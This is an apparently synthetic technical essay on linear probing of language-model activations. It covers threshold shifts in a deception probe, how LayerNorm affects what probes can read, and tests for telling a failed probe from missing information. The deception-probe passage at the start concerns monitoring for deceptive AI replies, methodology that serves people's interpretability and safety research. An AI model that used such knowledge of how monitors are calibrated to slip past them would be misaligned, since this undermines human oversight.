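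A deception probe might produce scores that average −2 for honest replies and 2 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With balanced training data and a threshold of 0, the probe wrongly flags about 2% of honest replies. In one new dataset, only 1% of replies are deceptive and nothing else has changed. In another, half the replies are still deceptive, but a different prompt format raises every score by 3.

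| Change in the new data | Honest replies flagged with the old mean | Honest replies flagged with the new mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1% of replies are deceptive | 2% | 48% |
| A new format raises every score by 3 | 84% | 2% |

When deception is rare, the new mean lies almost at the centre of the honest replies, so recentring puts the threshold there too. When the format changes, recentring cancels the resulting shift exactly. The change in the mean is not enough to identify its cause, and both causes can act at once. Some labelled examples from the new data would help to separate them. A set of neutral prompts written in both formats would also help, because any difference between the means of the two versions must come from the format.

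Some common metrics, such as AUROC, hide this problem. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so adding a constant to all the scores does not change it. A probe can therefore have an excellent AUROC on each of two datasets and still need a different threshold for each. Pooling the datasets exposes the shift, because scores from one are then ranked against scores from the other.

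Estimating a new mean also adds noise. With n examples, the estimated mean's error along the probe direction is typically the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, or about a third of a standard deviation for ten examples. A fitted intercept absorbs this error if training and testing use the same estimate, but re-estimating the mean for every small batch moves the threshold each time. Gao et al. and *From Associations to Activations* avoid this by calculating the mean on the training data and subtracting that same mean from the test data.

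## Does dividing each token by its own size hide information?

Dividing each activation by its own size can erase information that a linear probe needs, but experiments so far have found only small losses. The risk depends on whether the probe's boundary needs an intercept and on how much the activations vary in size.

### Which steps can a probe absorb?

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) splits the LayerNorm formula into four steps, and a probe can largely absorb all of them except the division.

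| Step | Operation | Can a linear probe absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate centring | Subtract the average m of the vector's coordinates | Yes, apart from the lost component along (1, 1, …, 1) |
| Division | Divide by the standard deviation s | No, because s differs between tokens |
| Gain | Multiply each coordinate by its entry in γ | Yes, unless a gain is zero |
| Shift | Add β | Yes, through the intercept |

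To show this, we can write Px for the vector x after coordinate centring. A probe with weights w and intercept b on the normalised copy gives the score

w·(γ ⊙ Px/s + β) + b = (v·x)/s + c

where v = P(γ ⊙ w) and c = b + w·β. The vector v and the constant c are the same for all tokens, so only s still varies. Because s is positive, multiplying the score by it does not change the sign. The probe therefore answers yes exactly when

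v·x + c·s > 0

A linear probe on LayerNorm's output is equivalent to a probe on the raw activation x whose intercept, cs, is proportional to the token's size, s. An ordinary raw probe has a fixed intercept, so the two can have the same boundary only when c is zero. The same argument holds for RMSNorm, with the root mean square r in place of s and no centring or shift.

Normalising a token loses little information if we count degrees of freedom. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) points out that LayerNorm has no inverse. Multiplying a vector by a positive number, or adding the same number to all its coordinates, doesn't change the output. The output therefore has two fewer degrees of freedom than the input, or 766 instead of 768 in the smallest GPT-2. RMSNorm removes only one, the vector's length.

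### When does division destroy a boundary?

Dividing an activation h by a positive number cannot change the sign of w·h, so a boundary through the origin classifies every token the same way before and after division. Refitting the probe may still give different weights, because division changes how far each token lies from the boundary.

Dividing each token's activation by its own size can make two classes inseparable if a linear probe needs an intercept to separate them. Suppose the activations have a single coordinate, equal to 1 for false statements and 3 for true ones. A threshold of 2 separates them, but dividing each value by its own size turns both into 1.

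Now add a second coordinate that always equals 1. Dividing each vector by its length gives

(1, 1) → (0.71, 0.71)
(3, 1) → (0.95, 0.32)

and a line still separates the two. The weights (1, −2) with no intercept give scores of −0.71 and 0.32. The constant coordinate lets the probe replace the rule "the first coordinate exceeds 2" with "the first coordinate exceeds twice the second", and this new boundary passes through the origin.

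In real models, a large, steady mean activation μ could play the same part as the second coordinate in the example. A probe can use a weight along μ instead of an intercept. Its boundary then passes through the origin, so dividing a token by its size doesn't move it across the boundary. If so, the offset that can slow a probe's training also protects its threshold. This is an inference from the algebra, and it holds only as far as the component along μ is steady. If the second coordinate varied between 0.9 and 1.1, the threshold on the first would move between 1.8 and 2.2, still between 1 and 3. If it varied between 0.4 and 1.6, the threshold would range from 0.8 to 3.2, and the probe would make mistakes.

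A large shared component also makes the divisor vary less between tokens. The vectors (1, 100) and (3, 100) have lengths of 100.005 and 100.045, so division scales them by almost the same factor. But (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so they become identical after division and no probe can separate them.

### Division can also create a boundary

A probe on the normalised activations can succeed where a probe on the raw activations fails. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) demonstrates this with the XOR problem, in which no straight line separates the class containing (0, 0) and (1, 1) from the class containing (0, 1) and (1, 0).

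A version of the construction takes three steps:

1. Replace each point (x, y) with (x − y, 0.5). The first class becomes two copies of (0, 0.5), and the second becomes (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).
2. Divide each vector by its length. The first class becomes (0, 1), and the second becomes (−0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, 0.45).
3. Read the second coordinate, which is 1 for the first class and 0.45 for the second.

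Steps 1 and 3 are linear apart from an added constant, so the division provides the nonlinearity. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this kind of operation folding. It suggests that if a coordinate represents temperature, with cold negative and hot positive, folding can separate both extremes from ordinary temperatures. Conjecture also trained small networks with normalisation as their only nonlinearity, and they learned to separate two interlocking spirals. Neither example shows whether large language models use division this way.

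### Features that share a divisor

Division also makes the measured value of one feature depend on all the others. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) describes an activation as a sum of parts, such as a token's position, its type and the type of the token before it. An attention head can use a linear map to select only the position part from the raw activation. The same map applied to the normalised activation returns the position part divided by the length of the whole sum, so a change in the token's type can change the apparent position.

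Dividing each activation by its own length can reverse the order of the feature values a probe reads. Suppose a feature equals 2 in one activation and 4 in another, and the other coordinates, at right angles to it, have a combined length of 1 in the first and 12 in the second. After division, the feature is 0.89 in the first and 0.32 in the second. A threshold of 3 on the raw feature places the second activation above the first, but any threshold that separates them after division places the first above the second.

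Menary and colleagues prove that attention heads can read such parts independently from the normalised copy only if each part has a constant length and the parts are at right angles to each other. They expect a fully trained model to learn to manage interference between the parts on familiar inputs, but consider unfamiliar inputs a greater risk.

The experiments used models trained on addition. Artificially changing the lengths of the vectors used in attention by up to 10% made about 1% of the attention patterns studied jump to a different token. An alternative design, which normalises after the linear maps and so avoids the interference in theory, performed about as well as the standard design on familiar problems and worse on unfamiliar ones. If the interference were a serious handicap on unfamiliar problems, we would expect the alternative to do better on them. The theory also concerns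 attention heads, whereas a probe trained on the normalised copy can choose new weights that compensate for part of the interference.

### How much do lengths vary?

If all tokens had the same length, dividing by it would only rescale the dataset. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* measured how much token lengths vary in real models, three-quarters of the way through each network. The table gives the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of their mean, averaged over ten text collections.

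| Model | Last token of the prompt | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The choice of tokens matters more than the choice of model in most of these comparisons. When a probe reads the last token of each prompt in Llama or Qwen, normalisation divides every activation by nearly the same number. The divisor varies more when the probe pools all prompt tokens, mainly because the first token's activation has an unusual norm.

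Gemma is the most useful test for probes on the last token because its activation lengths vary so much there. Unit-length and raw probes matched closely in Gemma too. The differences were small, as the figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show.

| Task | Raw activation | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
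| Toxicity (CivilComments) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

These results cover truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, which are all yes-or-no properties. They are weaker evidence about numerical properties, where the probe must recover an amount and not just which side of a boundary it falls on.

### A test with sentence trees

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, tested LayerNorm itself, using structural probes. A structural probe tries to recover a sentence's grammatical tree, in which lines connect related words, such as a verb and its object. It learns a matrix B so that, for words with activations xᵢ and xⱼ,

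‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between the two words in the tree

The probe then predicts a tree by joining all the words with the shortest possible set of connections. Its score is the proportion of true connections it recovers.

A structural probe, like a classifier, can absorb three of LayerNorm's steps. The shift β cancels when we subtract one activation from the other, and the probe's matrix B can incorporate the gain and the centring. The division remains, and it affects a structural probe more than a classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, because dividing two words' activations by different numbers changes the distance between them.

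Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2's raw residual stream and on its layer-normalised copy, using newspaper sentences with known syntax trees. They placed a probe after the embeddings and after every attention and feed-forward block. The best raw probe scored 0.7755 and the best normalised probe 0.7741, a difference of about 47 out of 33,686 connections. Averaged over all depths, the normalised probes scored 0.0050 lower. The gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the raw activations become much longer.

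Lost information is not the only possible explanation for the gaps at deeper layers. Vigneaux and colleagues used the same learning rate for their probes at every depth, so the large raw activations could also have affected training. They trained only one probe at each point, so the normal variation between training runs is unknown.

The result is good evidence that division hides little grammatical structure in one small LayerNorm model. It does not cover larger models, RMSNorm or other properties. It also does not test the offset, because subtracting one raw activation from another cancels the mean activation, and a structural probe has no intercept.

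### Why feature directions may survive

Two theoretical arguments help explain why these losses are so small. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, looked for directions that a model uses in a task, such as choosing between "she" and "he". They started from the difference between the model's scores for the two words and worked backwards to find the direction in an earlier layer that most increases this difference. Each LayerNorm on the way could rotate that direction.

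They show that it usually turns very little. If a later part of the model reads the normalised copy along a direction n, the direction in the raw activation x that most increases this reading is

P(n − the component of n along Px)/‖Px‖

LayerNorm therefore removes only two components from n, one along the activation itself (after coordinate centring) and one along (1, 1, …, 1). A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little of either. For GPT-Neo-1.3B, the theorem limits the expected angle between the directions computed with and without LayerNorm to about 2.5 degrees. On three tasks, the cosine similarities between these directions were 0.998 to 0.999.

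The theorem assumes a random direction, but some probe directions are far from random. A probe with a surrogate bias has extra weight along μ, and if most activations also point along μ, LayerNorm removes much of that weight. The argument also concerns small changes to a single activation. Because LayerNorm divides by ‖Px‖, the same change has less effect on a longer activation, so comparisons between tokens whose activations differ in length remain distorted.

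*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) starts from how transformers use their activations. Attention copies information between tokens through linear maps, and another linear map produces the final scores for the next token. If one of these maps reads a feature through a fixed weight vector, all activations with the same feature value must have the same dot product with that vector. The feature therefore has a fixed direction that a linear probe can find.

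Suppose an activation is αd plus other features, where d is the feature's direction and α is its strength. LayerNorm turns αd into (α/s)(γ ⊙ Pd), where P subtracts the mean, s is the token's standard deviation, and γ is the learned scale. The new direction is the same for every token, provided that d does not lie along (1, 1, …, 1), but the strength now depends on s. A probe can still find the direction and the sign of α, but without information about s it generally cannot recover the exact value of α or apply a fixed threshold to it.

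This theory covers less than its title suggests because it assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, and the existence of a fixed direction follows almost immediately from that assumption. It does not show that the model reads truthfulness, or any other property a researcher chooses, in this way. Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output, so the model did not have to store the answer linearly. In some runs this network recovered the answer from the activations with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%.

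*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects more broadly to the common assumption that the residual stream behaves linearly because it is a running sum. Adding a vector at one layer also changes what every later block computes, through the normalisation and the nonlinear functions, so the final effect is not simply the added vector. The running sum alone therefore does not guarantee that linear methods will work, and each method needs its own evidence.

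The objection is strongest against methods that change activations or decode a middle layer with the model's final output map, because these methods rely on how one layer relates to another. A probe only requires that a property be linearly readable at the layer where the probe was trained. Still, the objection weakens any argument that a property must be linearly readable because of how transformers are built.

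### Which copy to probe

In a pre-norm model, the normalised copy of an activation is the right one to probe to learn what the next block can use. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* notes that two activations with the same direction produce the same output from a GPT-2 feed-forward block, whatever their lengths. A probe on the raw activations that relies on length would therefore detect something this block cannot use.

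The researcher also has to pick the right normalisation. In GPT-2, attention and the feed-forward block each have their own LayerNorm, and the feed-forward block takes its input from the stream after attention has added its output. In GPT-J, the two run in parallel on the same normalised copy of the stream.

The raw stream is the better choice for studying what the model carries forward to all later layers, because a difference in length can become a difference in direction further on. Suppose two activations are (10, 0) and (1, 0). RMSNorm makes them identical as inputs to the next block, which therefore adds the same vector to each, say (0, 1). The results, (10, 1) and (1, 1), point 6° and 45° away from the original direction, so the following block receives different inputs. This may help explain why length affected text quality in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm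 Decomposition*, even though it revealed little about the concepts. When activations were turned strongly towards a concept, making them 20% longer at the same angle reduced the damage to the model's text prediction by a factor of about 1.8.

Comparing layers or models on raw activations requires care. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) probed the raw stream at five layers of three models. Across those layers, the average length of the activation vectors grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in Llama, so a fixed penalty or learning rate would have different effects at different layers. Dividing all of a layer's activations by one constant removes this difference in scale and preserves the relative lengths of the token vectors.

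Software can also mix raw and normalised activations without warning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how the Hugging Face library, a common tool for running open models, saves activations from Llama and Qwen2. The library saves the raw vector after every layer except the last, where it saves the vector after the final RMSNorm. A sudden change in a probe's score at the last layer may therefore come from this switch rather than from the layer's computation.

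## How can a failed probe be told from missing information?

A low score on a linear probe is compatible with four claims about the model:

1. The probe fits badly, and a better-trained linear probe on the same activations would score well.
2. The activations contain the information, but not in a form that a linear probe can read.
3. The information is absent at this layer or token but present elsewhere in the model.
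4. The model does not have the information at all.

A probe's score alone is not enough to tell a failed probe from missing information. If a probe gives two inputs different scores, their activations must differ, but if it gives them the same score, their activations may still differ. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves this in general form. A probe can therefore show that information is missing only if its output preserves everything in the activation, and a linear probe reduces thousands of coordinates to one number.

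### Two measures of information

The standard measure of how much an activation X reveals about a label Y is their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who sees X and has unlimited computing power.

Such an observer makes the standard too easy to meet. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the plans it describes even though an opponent cannot read it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that the exact prompt can be recovered from a model's hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions of the underlying proof hold for GPT-2. If the wording of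 a statement determines whether it is true, the hidden states have the highest possible mutual information with its truth. The same would apply to an untrained network, since transformers with random weights almost surely give different hidden states for different prompts. By this standard, a model could almost never lack information about its input.

Usable information replaces the ideal observer with a chosen class of probes, V:

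I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any probe in V can reach with X as input. H_V(Y) is the lowest average it can reach without X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Under some restrictions on V, it reduces to familiar scores such as R².

The XOR problem from the previous section, where no straight line separates the two classes, shows that a linear probe can fail even when no information is missing. If the four points are equally common, the mutual information between point and class is 1 bit. The best linear probe can only give each class a probability of 0.5, so the information usable by linear probes is 0 bits, but a small nonlinear probe can recover the full bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can make more information usable without creating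 new information. Alain and Bengio observed this as a photograph passed through the layers of an image network.

The four claims differ in which probes can use the information, and where. When the fit is bad, linear probes could use much of the information, but training failed to find a probe that does. When the property is not linearly readable, linear probes can use little of the information, but some wider class of probes can use much more. When the property is absent at a layer or token, no class of probes we are willing to consider can use much information about it there, and when it is absent from the model, the same is true at every layer and token. "Absent" is therefore usually relative to the classes of probes considered. An exception arises because, in most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "Paris is the capital of France", the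 activation at "capital" cannot show whether the statement is true, because it does not depend on the later word "France".

### A test that leaves the information unchanged

Centring, standardising and full-rank whitening do not change the information that linear probes can use. Each replaces every activation h with A(h − c), where c is a fixed vector and A is an invertible matrix. A probe's weights can absorb A and its intercept can absorb c, so the set of possible linear probes stays the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats this kind of invariance as a requirement for any principled family of probes. Linear probes without an intercept do not meet it, because they cannot absorb c.

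A simple test is to train the same kind of probe on the original and the transformed activations, using the same examples, and compare the scores on held-out data. If the transformation raises the score, the original training missed a better linear probe, so the low score was a probe failure caused by the fitting or the regularisation. If the transformation lowers the score, as when centring alone ruined Wang and colleagues' probes of word frequency, training on the transformed activations missed a solution that the original probe had found.

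If the score does not change, a bad fit is less likely, but both probes might still have stopped training too early, had too few examples or had a poorly chosen penalty. The other three claims also remain unresolved.

The test works only if the transformation is reversible. Keeping only the first 50 principal components is not reversible, because it discards the rest. Whitening can also be irreversible, which is easy to miss. With 500 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the centred training data vary along at most 499 directions, so whitening cannot give the others a variance of one. Dividing each activation by its own length is also unsuitable for the test, because the divisor differs between tokens. The mean and the scales should be computed from the training data alone, and a rise in the score counts only if it exceeds the usual variation between random splits.

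### Checking the fit

A fault in the fit makes later results hard to interpret, so the checks on the fit come first.

The probe needs an unpenalised intercept, and a regression probe also needs its targets centred by subtracting their training mean. In regression, a high correlation with the targets but a poor R² suggests that the offset is wrong. In classification, a high AUROC but poor accuracy suggests the same.

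The researcher should then run the solver to convergence. A small gradient can be misleading, so the researcher should also refit with a tighter tolerance and check that the held-out score stays the same.

The probe's regularisation penalty can suppress a small signal if it is too strong, or let the probe fit noise if it is too weak. The researcher should therefore try a wide range of strengths and choose between them on validation data, kept separate from both the training and the test data. If the best value is at either end of the range, the range is too narrow.

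A learning curve, which plots the held-out score against the number of training examples, shows whether the probe simply needs more data. Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the class averages are 2 apart along one direction. With unlimited data, a linear probe classifies 84% of examples correctly. A difference-of-means probe trained on n examples per class has an accuracy of about

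Φ(2 / √(4 + 8,192/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 8,192/n comes from the noise in the estimated direction. The accuracy is 59% with 100 examples per class, 72% with 1,000 and 82% with 10,000. A researcher with 200 examples in total could mistake a clearly readable property for a nearly absent one, but the steep curve would reveal the problem.

Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, give an example from outside language. They re-examined a claim about BIOT and CBraMod, two models pretrained on brain recordings. Earlier work had reported that a short extra round of training on unlabelled recordings raised a linear probe's AUROC for detecting epileptic seizures by up to 36 points on a scale of 100. By default, the released code applied the extra training to a randomly initialised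 network and compared the result with the pretrained one.

After correcting this, Johny and Sankoorikal still found a gain of 9.2 points for BIOT on one dataset, with a fixed recipe of ten passes through the training data. Standardising the features brought the gain within 2 points of zero under the same recipe. Since standardising is reversible, most of the gain must have come from the probe. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay and training for longer on the raw features cut the gain to 1.7 points. The score of the original, unadapted BIOT rose from 51.3, barely above chance, to 73.6. Anyone who saw only the 51.3 might have concluded that the model had no linearly readable information about seizures.

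It was unclear whether the tuned probes had converged, because 864 of the 1,010 selected fits used a setting at the edge of the search range. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore fitted 840 logistic regressions on BIOT's features, choosing the penalties on validation data, and all 840 converged. None of their eight comparisons showed an improvement for the adapted model over either the original or a version adapted on random noise. Five comparisons supported a difference of less than 3 points. The other three were inconclusive, and the widest interval included a gain of 10.8 points. These results support the finding that adaptation adds little, but they do not rule out a moderate benefit in some settings.

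### How weak a signal could the probe find?

Even a converged and tuned probe can miss a faint signal, so a low score is hard to interpret without a measure of the probe's sensitivity. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes this point about existing practice, which uses control tasks to check whether high scores are trustworthy but has few ways to check whether low scores are meaningful.

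A direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant a known signal in the real activations:

1. Give each activation a random label y, either 1 or −1.
2. Pick a direction u of length one and add αyu to each activation, where α sets the strength of the signal.
3. Run the complete procedure on the result, including preprocessing and the choice of penalty.
4. Repeat with several strengths and directions, and record the weakest signal that the probe finds reliably.

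α is best measured in units of σ, the standard deviation of the activations along u. If the activations are normally distributed along u, a probe that reads only that direction has an accuracy of Φ(α/σ), or 69% when α is half of σ. The directions should include some with low variance, because a ridge penalty suppresses those most. If the probe misses a planted signal that an ideal probe would read with 90% accuracy, its low score on the real property is weak evidence that the information is missing.

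Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, planted signals to calibrate a related test for matching training checkpoints of a small transformer by their internal measurements. The test detected a planted signal only when it was much stronger than the corresponding component of the real measurements. Truong thinks an insensitive test is unlikely to explain the negative result, but the calibration does not rule out a real signal too weak to detect.

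A single, very strong planted signal is a weaker check. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on synthetic data, where it scored 100% when the data explicitly encoded the answer and about chance when they did not. The same kind of probe then read answers to four-way multiple-choice questions from the final layer of two models, scoring 43.76% on an ordinary model and 26.19% on Cloe, a converted version of it, with chance at 25%. The paper concludes that the information is largely absent from Cloe's representation. The synthetic test shows that the probe can find a perfect signal, but it is little evidence that the probe can find a faint one. The score on the ordinary model is a better control because it comes from real activations. Together, these results support the narrower claim that Cloe's final layer has little linearly readable information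 about the answers.

When a prompt states a property outright, researchers can check a probe by testing whether it detects that property. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a Gemma model represents the paths it could have taken but did not, and the probe found nothing. This probe compared activations with averaged embeddings of random labels, and a follow-up showed that it could not reliably identify even states written in the prompt. An ordinary linear probe read the model's choice from the activations with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00. The paper therefore restates its negative result as a failure of the measurement.

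Statistics can also put a limit on what a test could have detected. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tried to predict from activations early in a coding agent's work whether the attempt would fail. The agents made ten attempts at each task, so the comparison could pair failures and successes on the same task and exclude differences in difficulty. For one of the two models, the average AUROC was 0.513 and the standard error was 0.0193. A test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.80 standard errors, so the smallest detectable AUROC was

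0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe the early signal as weak rather than absent, since an AUROC of 0.53 would fit the data. Their procedure scored 1.000 on a feature that encoded the outcome and near chance on noise. But the power calculation covers only noise in the evaluation, so it cannot show that training would have found a signal of that size in a 2,048-dimensional activation. Planting weak signals would test training as well as evaluation.

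### Other places and other forms

Once the probe is known to be sensitive enough, the next step is to train it at other layers and tokens. If it succeeds at any of them, the model doesn't lack the information. The best layer is often unstable. In *Legible Failures*, a study of 16 models, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) chose the layer on validation data, and their choice changed between random seeds for 10 of the models. Choosing it on the test data would have inflated the scores, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

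The position of the token matters as much. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step at which a model's written reasoning becomes impossible to rescue. With a 4-billion-parameter model, no single probe beat a simple rule based on the length of the reasoning. For about half of the texts, though, the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels were also uncertain because they relied on 4 to 16 sampled continuations at each step checked. Noisy labels limit the score any probe can reach, and here that limit is unknown. Subhnil and colleagues conclude that a probe may still be able to find the step.

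If a linear probe fails everywhere it should work, a nonlinear probe can test whether the information is encoded nonlinearly. The comparison is fair only if both probes receive the same examples, preprocessing and tuning. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) compares a carefully tuned network with three hidden layers to several linear probes. Its logistic regression uses standardised activations, while its difference of class means uses raw ones. If the network outperforms the difference of means, the cause could therefore be scaling, fitting or nonlinear structure. The cleanest baseline is a linear probe trained to convergence on the same inputs as the nonlinear probe.

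Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, shows why this baseline matters. Nadaf tried to read a model's answer from its activations on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. The study used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and output map to an earlier layer, and a version of the tuned lens, which first adjusts the scale and offset of each coordinate. In ten task-and-model combinations, adding a vector to the activations could produce correct answers, but the logit lens could not read them. A trained network with one hidden layer found the answer in five of the ten. In one of these five, it put the first letter of a word among its ten best guesses 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens.

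In these five cases, the results show that the information was present and that the model's output map could not decode it at the layers tested. They do not establish Nadaf's conclusion that the information was encoded nonlinearly, because neither lens is a linear probe trained to find the answer, and an ordinary trained linear probe might also have found it.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

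A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, so a high score needs checking. The simplest check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, which shows what the probe scores when there is no signal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) refitted each probe 200 times on shuffled labels and compared the real score with the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The paper warns against using the highest shuffled score instead, because it grows with the number of refits, so doing more of them makes the test harder to pass.

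In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more demanding check. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

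| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the network could also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 and barely affected its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help.

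*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions what selectivity measures. It argues that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal probe for the control simply memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy. In one comparison that Truong cites, a probe scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the control labels took 470.

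A control is most useful when it preserves the shortcut the probe might be using. Mehrafarin and Konstas worried that their probes might detect only how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from, since success was more common at early positions. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept the link between position and success. The real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

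Controls can also reveal that a score would be high whether or not the activations contained the information. When Nadaf's networks predicted the colour of an object, the right colour was among their ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time. With shuffled labels the figure was 88% to 99%, because there are few common colours and ten guesses cover most of them. The high real scores were therefore not evidence that the activations contained the colour, nor good evidence that they lacked it, since even a probe that read every colour perfectly could hardly have beaten the control.

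### What each claim predicts

The table sets out what the tests should show if each claim is true.

| Test | Badly fitted probe | Present but not linearly readable | Absent at this layer or token | Absent from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible rescaling, convergence, tuning or more data | Score rises | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Planted signal of realistic strength | Often missed | Found | Found | Found |
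| Well-fitted nonlinear probe at the same place | No clear advantage over a repaired linear probe | Beats the linear probe and its own control | No better than its control | No better than its control |
| Well-fitted linear probe at other layers and tokens | May succeed there too | May succeed, often later | May succeed | Fails everywhere |
| Answers that depend on the property | Possible | Possible | Possible | Do not occur |

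A probe can be poorly tuned and also be reading a layer that lacks the information, in which case repairing the fit will not recover it. The only evidence that the whole model lacks the information is failure to find it, so that claim needs the widest search, including tests of the model's behaviour.

### Evidence from the model's answers

A model's answers can show that it has the information even when a probe scores at chance. The test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the property, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy", because a single correct answer could come from a guess or a shortcut. If the model reliably accepts the true version and rejects the false one, a probe at chance on the same statements has either failed to extract the information or been applied to activations that don't contain it. The result is harder to interpret for models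 that reason in writing, because they may work out the answer over many tokens, and the activation at the end of the prompt may not have contained it.

A model's wrong answer does not show that it lacks the information. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this on 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a request for the word paired with one of the nouns. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so the model could not answer from memory. A linear probe read the standardised residual stream at the last token.

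Fourteen of the models made enough mistakes to analyse. On the prompts they got wrong, the probe picked the right word about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words in the prompt. The 95% interval for the average advantage over guessing was 10 to 30 percentage points. To check that the probe was not just picking a prominent or recent word, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the pairs fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer tended to follow the question, beating the guessing rate by 37 points on average. The models therefore often had linearly readable information about the right answer when they gave a wrong one. The probe was still wrong on about two-thirds of these prompts, and those failures could reflect any mixture of the four claims.

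*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a larger gap in a task with about 50 possible answers. On prompts the model answered incorrectly, a final-layer probe was right 74% of the time.

A model's poor answers in a single setting can also mislead. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could locate vectors injected into it. With one choice of layer and strength, a probe scored 83.1% while the model's own answers scored 37.7%. When the researchers chose the layer and strength to suit the model's answers, those answers scored 89.6%. A failed behavioural test, like a failed probe, is weak evidence of missing information unless researchers have tried a reasonable range of settings.

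### Testing whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that a linear rule can extract a property, but not that the model uses it. The property may be a by-product of other processing, or it may correlate with another property that the model does use. Truong summarises work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how much the property mattered for the model's task. Testing whether the model uses a property requires changing the activations and observing the output.

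Ablation removes the probe's direction and checks whether the behaviour changes. For a direction u of length one, a common version replaces h with

h − (u·h)u

which sets the component along u to zero. When activations are far from the origin, this can do much more than remove the property. In the toy model from the first section, the activations (6, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 2) have components of 6.6 and 5.4 along u = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Setting both to zero moves each activation by about 6 to remove a difference of only 1.2. We can avoid this by setting the component to its average:

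h − (u·(h − μ))u

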